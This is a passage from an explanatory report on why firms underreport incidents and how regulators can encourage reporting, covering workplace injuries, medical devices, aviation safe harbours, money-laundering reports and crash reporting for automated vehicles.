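Reports were only 13% below the projected 12,000, but they were probably much further below the actual number of severe injuries. Michaels wrote, partly on the basis of workers' compensation claims from states, that perhaps half or more of these injuries were going unreported. If he was right, there were more than 20,000 in 2015, and the projection was also far too low.

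The few direct checks mostly support him. Massachusetts health officials used compensation claims to identify 120 of the most serious amputations and found that employers had reported 38 of them, or 32%, to OSHA. The inspector general surveyed 26 states that run their own safety programmes, but only nine answered. One said that employers left less than 25% of injuries unreported, and another said about 50%. Only three of the nine used compensation data to look for missing reports.

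The most detailed evidence is from Michigan, where all 134 hospitals must report work-related cases to a state monitoring system. Reilly, Wang and Rosenman (2022), in *Evaluation of the characteristics of workers injured on the job requiring hospitalization*, matched hospital records from 2016 to 2018 with employers' reports by worker's name, company, date and type of injury. Employers had reported 1,260 cases and hospitals 2,238, with 611 on both lists. The researchers concluded that employers had failed to report 1,627 of the 2,887 known cases, or 56%.

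That figure leaves out cases on neither list. With those included, the two-list formula gives a total of about 4,600, of which employers reported only 27%. The true share could be lower still, because some employers shift the cost of an injury to the worker's ordinary health insurance. Hospitals identify work-related cases mainly by checking whether workers' compensation is the payer, so an injury hidden this way could be missing from both lists. Missed matches between the lists would make the estimated share too low, but the researchers allowed for misspellings and different versions of company names.

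Hospitals had recorded fewer than half of the cases that employers reported, but they still gave the state the names of many workers whose employers had reported nothing. Inspectors visited only 130 of those 1,627 cases, choosing ones where the hazard seemed correctable, and cited about 100 for failing to report. An employer that failed to report a hospitalisation the state knew of therefore had about a 6% chance of a citation. At that rate, the penalty in the worked example would have to be close to $30,000 for reporting to be cheaper.

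Inspectors visited 465 workplaces in all, including many whose employers had reported the injury. At 53% of them, the hazard that had put someone in hospital was still there. One roofer broke his leg falling 22 feet from a steep roof. His employer didn't report it, and when inspectors came 181 days later, its workers still had no protection against falls.

Michaels argues, with several examples, that reporting leads employers to fix hazards. The Michigan inspections give little support to this as a general claim. When inspectors arrived, the hazard remained at 54% of the workplaces whose employers had reported the injury and 51% of those whose employers had not. The comparison is a little unfair to employers who had reported, because inspectors typically reached them within a month, which left them less time to make repairs. Reports are still useful if they send inspectors to dangerous workplaces.

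Federal enforcement was also weak. OSHA issued 1,865 citations for late reporting between January 2015 and April 2017, a period in which it may have missed severe injuries at an estimated 23,000 employers. The Department of Labor OIG sampled 21 cases that employers had reported two to 47 days after the event and found that OSHA should have imposed penalties in 17 but hadn't. The auditors recommended guidance and training on how to detect missing reports. According to EHS Daily Advisor's *Fatalities and Injuries Are Underreported, Says OIG*, OSHA replied that it was unclear what more it could do without new powers to share information or substantially more money.

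Less serious injuries are also missing from the records. *Analyzing Workers' Compensation Claims and Payments* cites research that linked the BLS survey of employers to compensation claims in six states. The survey missed almost 340,000 injuries that kept workers off the job, compensation records missed more than 180,000, and about 69,000 were in neither. In California, compensation records capture about 75% of such injuries, and the survey is roughly as complete, according to *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occupational Health*. Compensation records can therefore reveal many missing reports, but an injury's absence from them is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

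### Medical devices and cyberattacks

Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. According to MedTech Dive, manufacturers filed 71% on time, 4.5% between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% (about 400,000) after more than 180 days. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so some of those may also have been late.

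MedTech Dive reports that most of the late filings came from three companies and involved 13 devices. Companies that file so many reports are unlikely to be late because they don't know the law. They may have been delaying bad news or working through a backlog, and the dates alone can't show which. The study also can't show how many events manufacturers never reported. An editorial in the same journal, quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025), calls for regulators to monitor devices using data from routine health care, which would give the FDA a second source.

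Outsiders sometimes discover cyberattacks that a company has kept quiet. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that listed American companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld but others later revealed. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was revealed, but by only 0.7% after a disclosed one. The researchers concluded that managers withhold the more damaging attacks, and estimated that managers disclose an attack only when investors already see about a 40% chance that it has happened.

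This is the clearest evidence in any of these fields that firms stay silent for strategic reasons, since ignorance of the rules would not make them more likely to keep quiet about the worst attacks. But the difference in share prices probably overstates how much worse the withheld attacks were. Serious attacks are more likely to come to light, so the minor ones that companies withheld may be missing from the data. Investors may also have marked the shares down because the company had concealed the attack. The study predates the SEC's 2023 disclosure rule, so it can't show whether companies have become more open since.

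### Ignorance or strategy

In Michigan, small employers were the least likely to report.

| Employees | Share of all known cases that employers reported | Share of hospital-recorded cases that employers reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 33% | 18% |
| 11 to 249 | 47% | 32% |
| 250 or more | 68% | 48% |

The second column is the fairer measure, because the first includes cases that are known only because the employer reported them. Both columns show the same pattern. A roofing firm with six workers may go for years without sending anyone to hospital, and it has no safety manager to tell it about the rule. Industries with little experience of OSHA also reported few of their cases. Employers in agriculture reported 8% of known cases, compared with 65% in manufacturing.

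Some employers mistakenly reported incidents that the rule did not cover, which could not have benefited them. Reilly and colleagues excluded 257 such reports, including heart attacks, car crashes and emergency department visits. They suggest that other employers may have thought they had complied because they had filed a compensation claim or recorded the injury in their own log. Earlier research they cite found that in four states, fewer than half of the employers required to keep an injury log did so.

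But small firms may have had more to gain from not reporting. If they expect fewer inspections than large firms do, the model predicts that they will report less even if they know the law. The differences by size therefore fit both explanations. Ignorance does not easily explain why employers with at least 250 workers failed to report half of the hospital-recorded cases, or why reporting hardly improved over three years in which employers had time to learn about the rule.

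A few employers were plainly hiding something. After a staffing agency reported that a worker had lost a finger, one manufacturer parked forklifts in front of the doors to a production line, turned off the lights and told workers to keep quiet while inspectors were in the building. Another employer waited three days to report a fall from a roof, and used the time to buy the missing safety equipment and coach his workers to say they had had it all along. Michaels, who describes both cases, thought that many small and medium-sized employers did not know about the rule and that others expected to lose little by not reporting.

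Much of the failure to report workplace injuries is probably not calculated. One reason to think so is that large numbers of employers did report, even though a 6% chance of a citation and penalties of a few thousand dollars would rarely have given a purely self-interested employer enough reason to. Habit, a sense of duty or a conscientious safety manager must often matter more than the expected penalty. The model is more useful for judging which way a change in penalties or inspections would push firms than for predicting how many will report.

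A regulator could separate the two explanations by writing to a random group of employers about the rule, without changing inspections or penalties. If reports from that group rose sharply, ignorance would have been the main problem. None of the research on OSHA's rule includes such a test.

### What a rise in reports means

The number of reports is the number of events multiplied by the share that firms report, so it can rise for different reasons. Suppose firms report 40% of 1,000 events, and the number of reports then rises from 400 to 540 in a year. At least three explanations fit this increase.

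| Events in the second year | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,350 | 40% | 540 |
| 1,000 | 54% | 540 |
| 900 | 60% | 540 |

In the last row, reports rise by 35% even though harm has fallen by 10%.

The problem disappears if the regulator knows how many reports it should receive. Many US workplaces must send OSHA a yearly summary of their injuries, and employers must fill one in even for a year with no injuries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) used census data to estimate how many workplaces owed a summary. That number barely changed between 2016 and 2018, from 451,000 to 459,000, while the share that filed rose from 35% to 46%. The increase in filings therefore reflected better compliance rather than more dangerous work. The GAO cautions that its estimates can't establish whether any employer broke the law, because the census categories don't exactly match the rule.

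OSHA had done little to pursue the missing summaries. In 2019 it identified nearly 220,000 employers that might not have filed, and it sent reminder postcards to about 27,000 of them. After the audit it tripled the number of postcards and began a nationwide programme to find employers that had not filed. Citations rose from 95 in 2019 to 369 in 2022, and GAO reports that more workplaces now file. OSHA increased both reminders and citations, so it is unclear which of them led to the improvement.

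OSHA uses the summaries to choose workplaces with high injury rates for inspection. This makes sense if employers report accurately, but an employer that records every injury can look more dangerous than a less safe competitor that records only half of its injuries. The prospect of inspection then gives employers another reason to underreport.

A regulator enforcing an event-triggered duty has no list of reports to expect, so it needs a second source to interpret a rise in reports. In Michigan, employers' reports of hospitalised workers rose by 31% between 2016 and 2018, from 370 to 484. Cases that only hospitals recorded rose by 16% over the same period, from 510 to 591. If injuries had stayed the same, better reporting by employers would have reduced the number of hospital-only cases, so at least part of the rise in reports probably came from more workers being hurt. But hospitals may also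 have become better at recording work injuries, which would increase the number of hospital-only cases too.

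## Ways to make reporting worthwhile and silence risky

A regulator that wants more reports can make reporting less burdensome, make discovery more likely or raise the penalty for getting caught. In the self-reporting model, these remedies change r, p and s. Two changes together may increase reporting even if each is too small to do so alone.

In the earlier example, a report costs the employer $2,000 on average because one report in three leads to a $6,000 inspection. Suppose that fines make up $4,500 of the $6,000, and that an employer that hides an injury has a 6% chance of getting caught. If caught, it pays the $6,000 plus a $1,000 penalty for not reporting.

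| Change to the rule | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $420 | Silence |
| No fines for employers that report | $500 | $420 | Silence |
| 10% chance of discovery | $2,000 | $700 | Silence |
| Both of these | $500 | $700 | Reporting |
| $30,000 penalty for not reporting, with no other change | $2,000 | $2,160 | Reporting |

Large penalties for failing to report seem the easiest remedy because they require no extra inspectors. But they can lead firms to file many unnecessary reports, as regulators fear has happened in banking.

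### Safe harbours in aviation

A safe harbour lowers r by promising reduced or no punishment to those who report. The best-known example followed the fatal crash of a TWA flight in 1974. According to AVweb's *ASRS*, a United Airlines crew had earlier run into trouble from the same fault on a night approach and told their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines.

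The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in 1975 with a voluntary reporting programme. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone, including pilots, mechanics and cabin crew, can report hazards and mistakes to the space agency NASA, which runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA deletes anything that might identify the people involved. It returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

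If the FAA learns of a violation from someone else, it can still record it, but it imposes no fine or suspension on a person who can prove they reported it to NASA within 10 days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no recorded violation in the previous five years, so the waiver works about once in that time. The 10 days can run from when the person should have known about the violation, so they can't extend the deadline by avoiding finding out.

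The waiver gives even a selfish pilot a reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude, the FAA has a 5% chance of finding out, and a suspension would cost the pilot $10,000. Filing a report then saves the pilot $500 on average. Pilots often file for this reason, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. The waiver would be worth nothing if the FAA had no other way of finding out, so this kind of safe harbour depends on a second source of information about violations.

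The waiver also covers only the person named on the report. A captain can't file on behalf of the first officer (Gilbert, 2007, *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system*), so NASA may receive several accounts of one event. NASA welcomes this because it gives a fuller picture, but it makes the number of reports a poor measure of the number of events.

The safe harbour does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports of either, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names attached. The system therefore protects people who report near misses and honest mistakes, and leaves accidents that cause serious harm to ordinary investigators.

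European Union law combines a similar promise with a duty to report. Under *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), pilots, engineers, air traffic staff and ground handlers must report certain events within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the authorities. The duty covers listed types of event that may pose a significant risk, including near collisions, so an airline can't avoid it by arguing that nobody was hurt. Employers must also run a voluntary channel for reporting other events.

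In return, the regulation promises a "just culture", in which staff are not punished for conduct that fits their training and experience. Gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts remain punishable. The British version, in *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, also withdraws some protections from people who seriously disregard an obvious risk and badly fail in their professional duty, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Before reporting a mistake, a mechanic must therefore guess how others will judge it. The more uncertain that judgement is, the less the promise reduces r.

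The EU had already tried a reporting duty with weaker protection. According to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021), a 2003 directive required countries to set up mandatory reporting, but people feared repercussions for reporting. Governments also kept data out of the shared European database because they feared others would use it to compare safety records for commercial purposes. This is good evidence that a legal duty doesn't remove the reasons for silence, but weaker evidence that the regulation's new protections do, since the regulation also clarified who had to report what.

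### Do firms that own up behave better?

A regulator that waives fines gives up some deterrence, which is easier to justify if the firms that report also become safer. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s Audit Policy has reduced penalties for companies that check their own compliance, disclose the violations they find and correct them. Some states went further by making the documents from these checks inadmissible in court.

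Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, compared 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with about 19,300 that had not. They matched the facilities by industry and by their inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. To measure environmental performance, they counted toxic releases outside routine operations, such as when a tank ruptures. After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer of these releases than the comparison group would suggest, or about 0.35 fewer a year. Regulators also inspected them 17% less often.

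The improvement was clear only at facilities with clean records. Their releases fell by 23%, compared with a statistically insignificant 7% at facilities with recent violations. Inspections also fell by 23% at the clean facilities but did not detectably change at the others. So regulators reduced inspections mainly where the evidence suggests it was safe to do so. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) also report that companies that disclosed violations improved their legal compliance.

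These results do not prove that disclosure made the facilities safer. Managers who had already decided to clean up may have been more willing to disclose, and matching on past records can't rule that out. The facilities also reported their own releases, so some of the fall could be due to underreporting, particularly as inspectors were visiting less. But a company that checks itself more carefully should notice more releases, which would make the true improvement larger than the measured one.

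The programme may also fail to draw out serious violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies disclosed were typically minor. This may be because a reduced fine is enough to make a paperwork error worth reporting, but not a leak that would also lead to lawsuits and an expensive repair.

Making reports very easy to file has another drawback. A report helps a regulator identify careful firms only if careless firms would find filing one too burdensome. Toffel and Short argue that regulators often destroy this signal by requiring almost nothing of firms that join voluntary programmes. A lower r therefore brings in more reports but makes each one a weaker guide to whether the regulator should trust the firm.

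### Hospitals, insurers and employees

A second source of information raises p, the chance that an unreported event is discovered. Michigan's hospitals were useful because they recorded injuries for their own purposes and had little stake in whether the employer had reported them. Insurers can also learn of an event when someone files a claim. A firm can keep an event from its insurer, but then it must bear the loss itself.

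*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report, as well as proof of loss, before settling a major claim. The report would explain what caused the event, which hospital records often don't. The paper also proposes that insurers pool their incident data, since a regulator gains little from evidence that each insurer keeps to itself. Insurers would still miss small losses that firms pay themselves and harm that no policy covers.

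Victims and customers usually notice direct harm, but they may not know who caused it. Someone whose bank details have been stolen often can't tell which company lost them. Employees are more likely to know what happened inside the firm, and are among the main sources of evidence about corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) covers all reported fraud cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

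| Who revealed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 19% |
| Industry regulators | 16% |
| Auditors | 14% |
| News media | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 6% |

Before Congress tightened the rules on corporate accounts in 2002, people with an explicit mandate to look for fraud revealed only 35% of the cases that came to light. Afterwards they revealed slightly more than half. These figures cover only frauds that somebody exposed, so they can't show how many remained hidden or who would have been best placed to find them. They do suggest that a regulator relying on auditors and its own staff will miss much of what others know.

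Employees who speak up risk their careers, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Laws against retaliation reduce that risk, and rewards can compensate for the risk that remains. American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers. Dyck and colleagues found that such rewards affected detection without increasing frivolous lawsuits. In a later summary, they add that money helps explain why employees come forward, while reputation generally matters little except to journalists covering large cases.

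A small change in each employee's willingness to speak can greatly change a firm's risk of exposure. Suppose 10 people know about an unreported injury, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling the regulator. The chance that at least one does is about 10%. If protection and rewards raise each person's chance to 5%, the chance that at least one tells the regulator rises to 40%, well above the 29% at which reporting became cheaper in the earlier example with a $1,000 penalty.

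But with only three witnesses, the risk would be 14%. Whistleblowing is therefore a weaker remedy in small firms, and a large firm can weaken it by telling fewer people about an incident. Telling fewer people also makes it harder for the firm to learn from what went wrong.

*Money Laundering and Whistleblowers* (Spagnolo and Nyreröd, 2021) proposes using fines and recovered assets to pay people who expose banks' severe and prolonged failures to prevent money laundering. Limiting rewards to serious cases would spare the regulator from paying for trivial tips, but an employee may not know in advance whether a case is serious enough.

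The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has run a programme of this kind since 2021. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals that year and imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties. Even a small share of that sum would be a large reward. But whistleblowers can't apply for awards until FinCEN finishes its rules, so the number of tips is weak evidence of how well payment works.

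### Random inspections

Inspections that follow reports raise r because a firm can reduce its chance of a visit by not reporting. Random inspections raise p without punishing the firms that report. They also help researchers find out whether inspections make workplaces safer.

Suppose a factory that averages five injuries a year has nine one year because of bad luck. If inspectors visit because of the high count, injuries will probably fall the next year whatever the inspectors do. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided much of this problem in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* by studying inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random. They compared 409 inspected workplaces in high-injury industries with 409 similar ones that had not been inspected.

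Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection, and their cost fell by 26%. The study found no effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or the survival of firms. The US Department of Labor rates the study's evidence of cause and effect as moderate. The researchers had to choose the comparison group themselves because they lacked the full list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, and inspectors had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces to visit. But injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the comparison more convincing.

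The source of the injury data matters as much as the random selection. After an inspection, an employer may prevent more injuries but also record more of those that still occur, so its log could show an increase even if the workplace became safer. Levine and colleagues avoided this problem by counting workers' compensation claims instead of injuries recorded in employers' logs.

Employers could still have discouraged claims after an inspection. If they had, minor claims would probably have disappeared first, raising the average cost of the rest. But the published figures imply that the average cost per claim fell by about 18%. This makes a real improvement in safety more likely, although a few very expensive injuries can skew an average.

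A regulator can also use random audits to estimate underreporting. If auditors examine randomly chosen workplaces and find that employers failed to report 30 of 100 injuries, they can apply that share, with a margin of error, to all the workplaces they sampled from. They can't do this with audits that follow complaints, because workplaces that draw complaints are probably worse than most.

Random inspections work less well for rare events. If one workplace in 500 has hidden a severe injury this year, 500 random visits will find at most one case on average. Inspectors who spend all their time on random visits would also neglect reports of known dangers. They could instead make enough random visits to measure underreporting and use their remaining time to follow up reports and other evidence.

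### When penalties bring too many reports

Higher penalties raise s, but they can make reports less useful when a firm has to judge whether an event is worth reporting. American banks, for example, must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of laundering money. A bank risks a fine if it misses a case, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the government raises that fine. A bank sees an imperfect signal about each transaction and decides whether to report it. The government sees only whether the bank filed a report and uses this to decide how hard to investigate.

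Suppose 100 of 10,000 transactions are money laundering. The bank's checks correctly classify 90% of both criminal and innocent transactions, so they flag 90 criminal transactions and 990 innocent ones. A report costs the bank $50, and unreported laundering has a 5% chance of being discovered. If we ignore the cost of the checks, the bank saves money by reporting flagged transactions once the fine for unreported laundering exceeds $12,000. Above about $892,000, the bank also saves money by reporting transactions that seem innocent.

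| Fine for missing a case | Reports | Criminal transactions found by 500 investigations |
|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | 0 | 5 |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | 1,080 | About 42 |
| Above $892,000 | 10,000 | 5 |

If the bank reports everything, investigators have no more idea where to look than if it had reported nothing. Takáts calls this crying wolf. In his model, the fine should fall as the harm from laundering grows, because the government investigates harder and that already makes silence riskier for the bank. If the chance of discovery in the example doubles to 10%, the largest useful fine drops to $446,000.

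Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, or a fee for each report. A $50 fee would double the cost of reporting in the example and raise the upper limit to about $1.8 million. A bank facing a $1 million fine would then stop reporting transactions that seem innocent. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, so that banks would still have a reason to be selective but the industry would pay no more overall. A fee does the opposite of a safe harbour, which is meant to make reporting cheaper. A regulator therefore needs to know whether it is receiving too few reports or too many.

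The American evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it. Takáts reports that FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, compared with 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not a transaction was suspicious. But prosecutors' priorities also changed after the attacks of September 2001, so excessive reporting may not explain the fall in prosecutions.

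In Italy, however, inspections led banks to file more suspicious transaction reports, particularly when the authorities then took further action. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* by comparing banks before and after inspections with other banks over the same period. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports. These banks had probably been reporting too little. Pressure can therefore improve reporting up to a point, as Takáts's model also predicts.

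American banks and other firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. According to FinCEN, 88.6% of the cases that the tax agency's criminal investigators opened in 2025 involved a main subject who appeared in at least one report under US banking-secrecy law. Only 11.7% of investigations began with such a report. The reports are therefore more useful as records to search during an investigation than as prompts to open one. A report that seems worthless today may help an investigator years later, a benefit that Takáts's model leaves out.

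The automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000 are a different problem, because fear of misjudging a customer does not explain their number. GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system from 2014 through 2023 to access only about 5.4% of the reports filed in those years. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut these reports by 65% in 2018 but suspicious activity reports by only 21%, according to FinCEN figures cited by GAO. A higher threshold is therefore a better remedy for automatic reports than for defensive ones. Law enforcement agencies objected that they would lose useful intelligence if thresholds rose.

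Reporting can also protect a firm without stopping the harm. According to BuzzFeed News, which helped investigate a large leak of suspicious activity reports, banks could flag a transaction, process it anyway and keep the profit, with little risk of prosecution. To prevent this, a safe harbour needs to require firms to correct the problems they report, as the EPA's policy does.

### Confidentiality and publicity

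Confidential reports have a lower r because rivals, journalists and people who might sue don't see them. Public reports let outsiders notice events that a firm left out. A customer who suffered an outage, for example, can check whether the company disclosed it. Making reports public therefore raises p for firms that hide events, but also raises r for firms that report them.

Removing names also makes underreporting harder to measure. The Michigan researchers needed workers' names to match employers' reports with hospital records. NASA deletes names, so outsiders can't run the same check on its reports. An independent body could match the reports with other records before removing the names, then publish only the estimated share of incidents that went unreported.

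The EU gives aviation safety authorities full online access to the European database, while other interested parties must request information under stricter conditions. This lets specialists look for patterns across countries, but the public has to trust them to act on what they find.

Anonymity is harder to maintain in an industry with few firms. A report about an unnamed airline's faulty valve could come from any of hundreds of companies. But according to Trout and colleagues, three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large AI models that other products depend on. A detailed report from one of them might identify it even without a name, and removing enough detail to prevent this could make the report useless to others.

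Some details are also dangerous to publish. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of 23 experts on how to report attacks on AI agents. The experts warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system. These risks are a reason for a regulator to delay or limit what it publishes. They are a weaker reason to keep an incident secret altogether, since a short notice can leave out the technical details.

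### How far the aviation model transfers

Pilots have unusually good reasons to report hazards. They may die in the next crash, and the regulator that offers the waiver also controls their licences. A chemical company's managers are less likely to be hurt when a tank bursts, and they may fear lawsuits most. The EPA can reduce its own fines, but it can't stop neighbours from suing.

A legislature could stop courts from using the reports as evidence. This would encourage companies to report, but could also make it harder for victims to prove what happened. A narrower rule would protect only the report itself, leaving victims free to use the underlying records and witnesses. Similarly, the FAA can't use a pilot's report to NASA but can still investigate the same violation from other evidence. Companies would still have some reason to stay silent under the narrower rule, because a report can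 alert people to an event they would not otherwise have investigated.

Competition is a smaller obstacle to reporting when a hazard is common to the whole industry. United could have shared its warning with little disadvantage to itself, and doing so might have saved TWA's passengers, because both airlines used the same approach charts. But a company that admits a flaw unique to its own product may help its rivals. Aviation has this problem too, as European governments' fear of commercial comparisons shows.

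Aviation's safe harbour for ASRS reports also excludes the worst events, such as those that cause deaths or major damage. Trout and colleagues similarly recommend a voluntary, anonymised database for AI, modelled on ASRS, and mandatory disclosure for severe incidents. The voluntary database should work best where many people see near misses, the regulator can waive a penalty they personally fear, and somebody else might report the event if they don't.

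## Crash reporting for automated vehicles

Since June 2021, companies that make or operate automated vehicles in the United States have had to report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. This is probably the longest-running national duty to report incidents involving an AI technology in everyday use. NHTSA imposed it through a Standing General Order, which it served on 108 companies, including carmakers, software firms and ride-hailing services (Inside Global Tech, 2021). The order applies only to the companies it names, currently 106. A named company therefore can't avoid reporting by deciding that the rule doesn't cover it, but a new company doesn't have to report until NHTSA adds it to the list.

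The order covers automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while the driver must always watch the road. The duties are lighter for Level 2, which gives a company a reason to describe its system that way. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, limits this by counting a prototype as an automated driving system if the developer intends the finished version to drive itself, even if a safety driver sits behind the wheel. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies have misclassified systems in both directions. This looks more like confusion than avoidance.

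### What companies must report

A company must report a crash on a public road within five days if the system was in use shortly beforehand and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag, or involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a report due by the 15th of the following month.

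Most of these are physical facts that an outsider could confirm. The definition of a crash also covers a vehicle that contributes to a collision without touching anything, such as a robotaxi that stops suddenly and makes the two cars behind it collide. NHTSA explains in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the scheme, that it wanted a broad and objective definition so that companies would not have to make subjective judgements.

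The five days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash. An unverified allegation in a lawsuit or a news story counts as notice, so a company can't wait to report until it has investigated. It files what it knows and updates the report later.

NHTSA has relaxed the deadlines twice. It originally required a report within one day, so that it could follow up quickly, and another after ten days, when the company would know more (NHTSA, 2021). *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the first change, which gave companies five days to report less serious crashes. The second change took effect in June 2025.

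| Event | 2021 | From May 2023 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | One day | One day | Five days |
| Air bag deployment | One day | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away | One day | Five days | Five days, but not for Level 2 |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with a damage threshold |
| No crashes that month | Report required | Report required | No report |

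The $1,000 damage threshold applies only when another vehicle hits the automated one. If the automated vehicle hits something, or is the only vehicle involved, the company must report the crash however small the damage. NHTSA wanted to exclude the many cases in which someone bumps into a stationary robotaxi. But the threshold also excludes crashes in which a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it, causing $900 in damage. The company estimates the damage itself, so it has some room to keep a borderline case below $1,000.

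The 2025 version also ended two useful checks. Companies no longer have to file a report for months without crashes, so a company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them. And when a crash involves two companies, such as a carmaker and a software supplier, usually only one now has to report it, unless the other has different information. This removes duplicates, but NHTSA loses a second account that could have exposed an omission in the first.

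In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Each version of the order lasts three years, so NHTSA must keep renewing it until then.

### The 30-second window

Driving systems often hand control back to the driver in situations they can't handle. Suppose a car travelling at 65 mph is heading for a stopped lorry, and the system does this one second before impact, when the car is about 95 feet away. The driver has no time to brake. If the order covered only crashes in which the system was driving at the moment of impact, this one would be missing from the data. The order therefore counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

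In 2022 NHTSA analysed 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot switched off less than a second before impact. A system may switch off because it can't handle a situation, so the timing doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to escape blame. But without the window, a company could have left such crashes out of its reports, whatever the reason.

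NHTSA defends the length of the window by citing the time a handover takes and "mode confusion", in which drivers aren't sure whether they or the system are in control. The order also counts failed attempts to switch a system on. A driver who lets go of the wheel, unaware that the system hasn't started, is in as much danger as one whose system has just switched off.

The window also captures crashes unrelated to the system. For example, a driver might switch off the system when leaving a motorway and hit a parked car 25 seconds later. The number of reports is therefore not a count of system failures. Requiring these extra reports still seems reasonable, because NHTSA estimates that each takes only about two hours of staff time, and the agency can discard irrelevant reports but can't investigate crashes it doesn't know about.

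### California's disengagement reports

California's trigger was much less objective. From 2014, companies testing automated cars there had to report each year how often the technology "disengaged", meaning that it failed or that safety required the test driver to take over. The second condition left the company to judge what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

Google replayed its drivers' takeovers in a simulator to decide which had been necessary for safety. Its first report listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, but its drivers had taken the wheel far more often than that. Apple reported roughly 69,500 disengagements for 2018, nearly all from before July. It then began counting only "important" ones, and recorded 28 over the next 56,000 miles or so. The change in what Apple counted explains most of the drop, though its cars may well have improved that year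 too.

Suppose two companies each test identical cars for 100,000 miles, and the human drivers at each company take over 200 times. One company reports all 200 takeovers, or one every 500 miles. The other reports only the 20 that would have ended in a collision according to its simulator, or one every 5,000 miles, so its cars seem ten times as safe. A company could also improve its figure by testing on empty roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous.

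By 2020, leading developers were publicly rejecting disengagements as a measure of safety. In 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the annual reports with data on more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck in the road. Crashes per mile had already become the more useful measure for comparing safety. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, publishes its mileage and compares its cars with human drivers using the crashes it reports to NHTSA.

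### Cruise's incomplete reports

An objective trigger makes it hard to deny that a crash is reportable, but the report can still be incomplete. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect her underneath, tried to pull over, and dragged her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, 2024).

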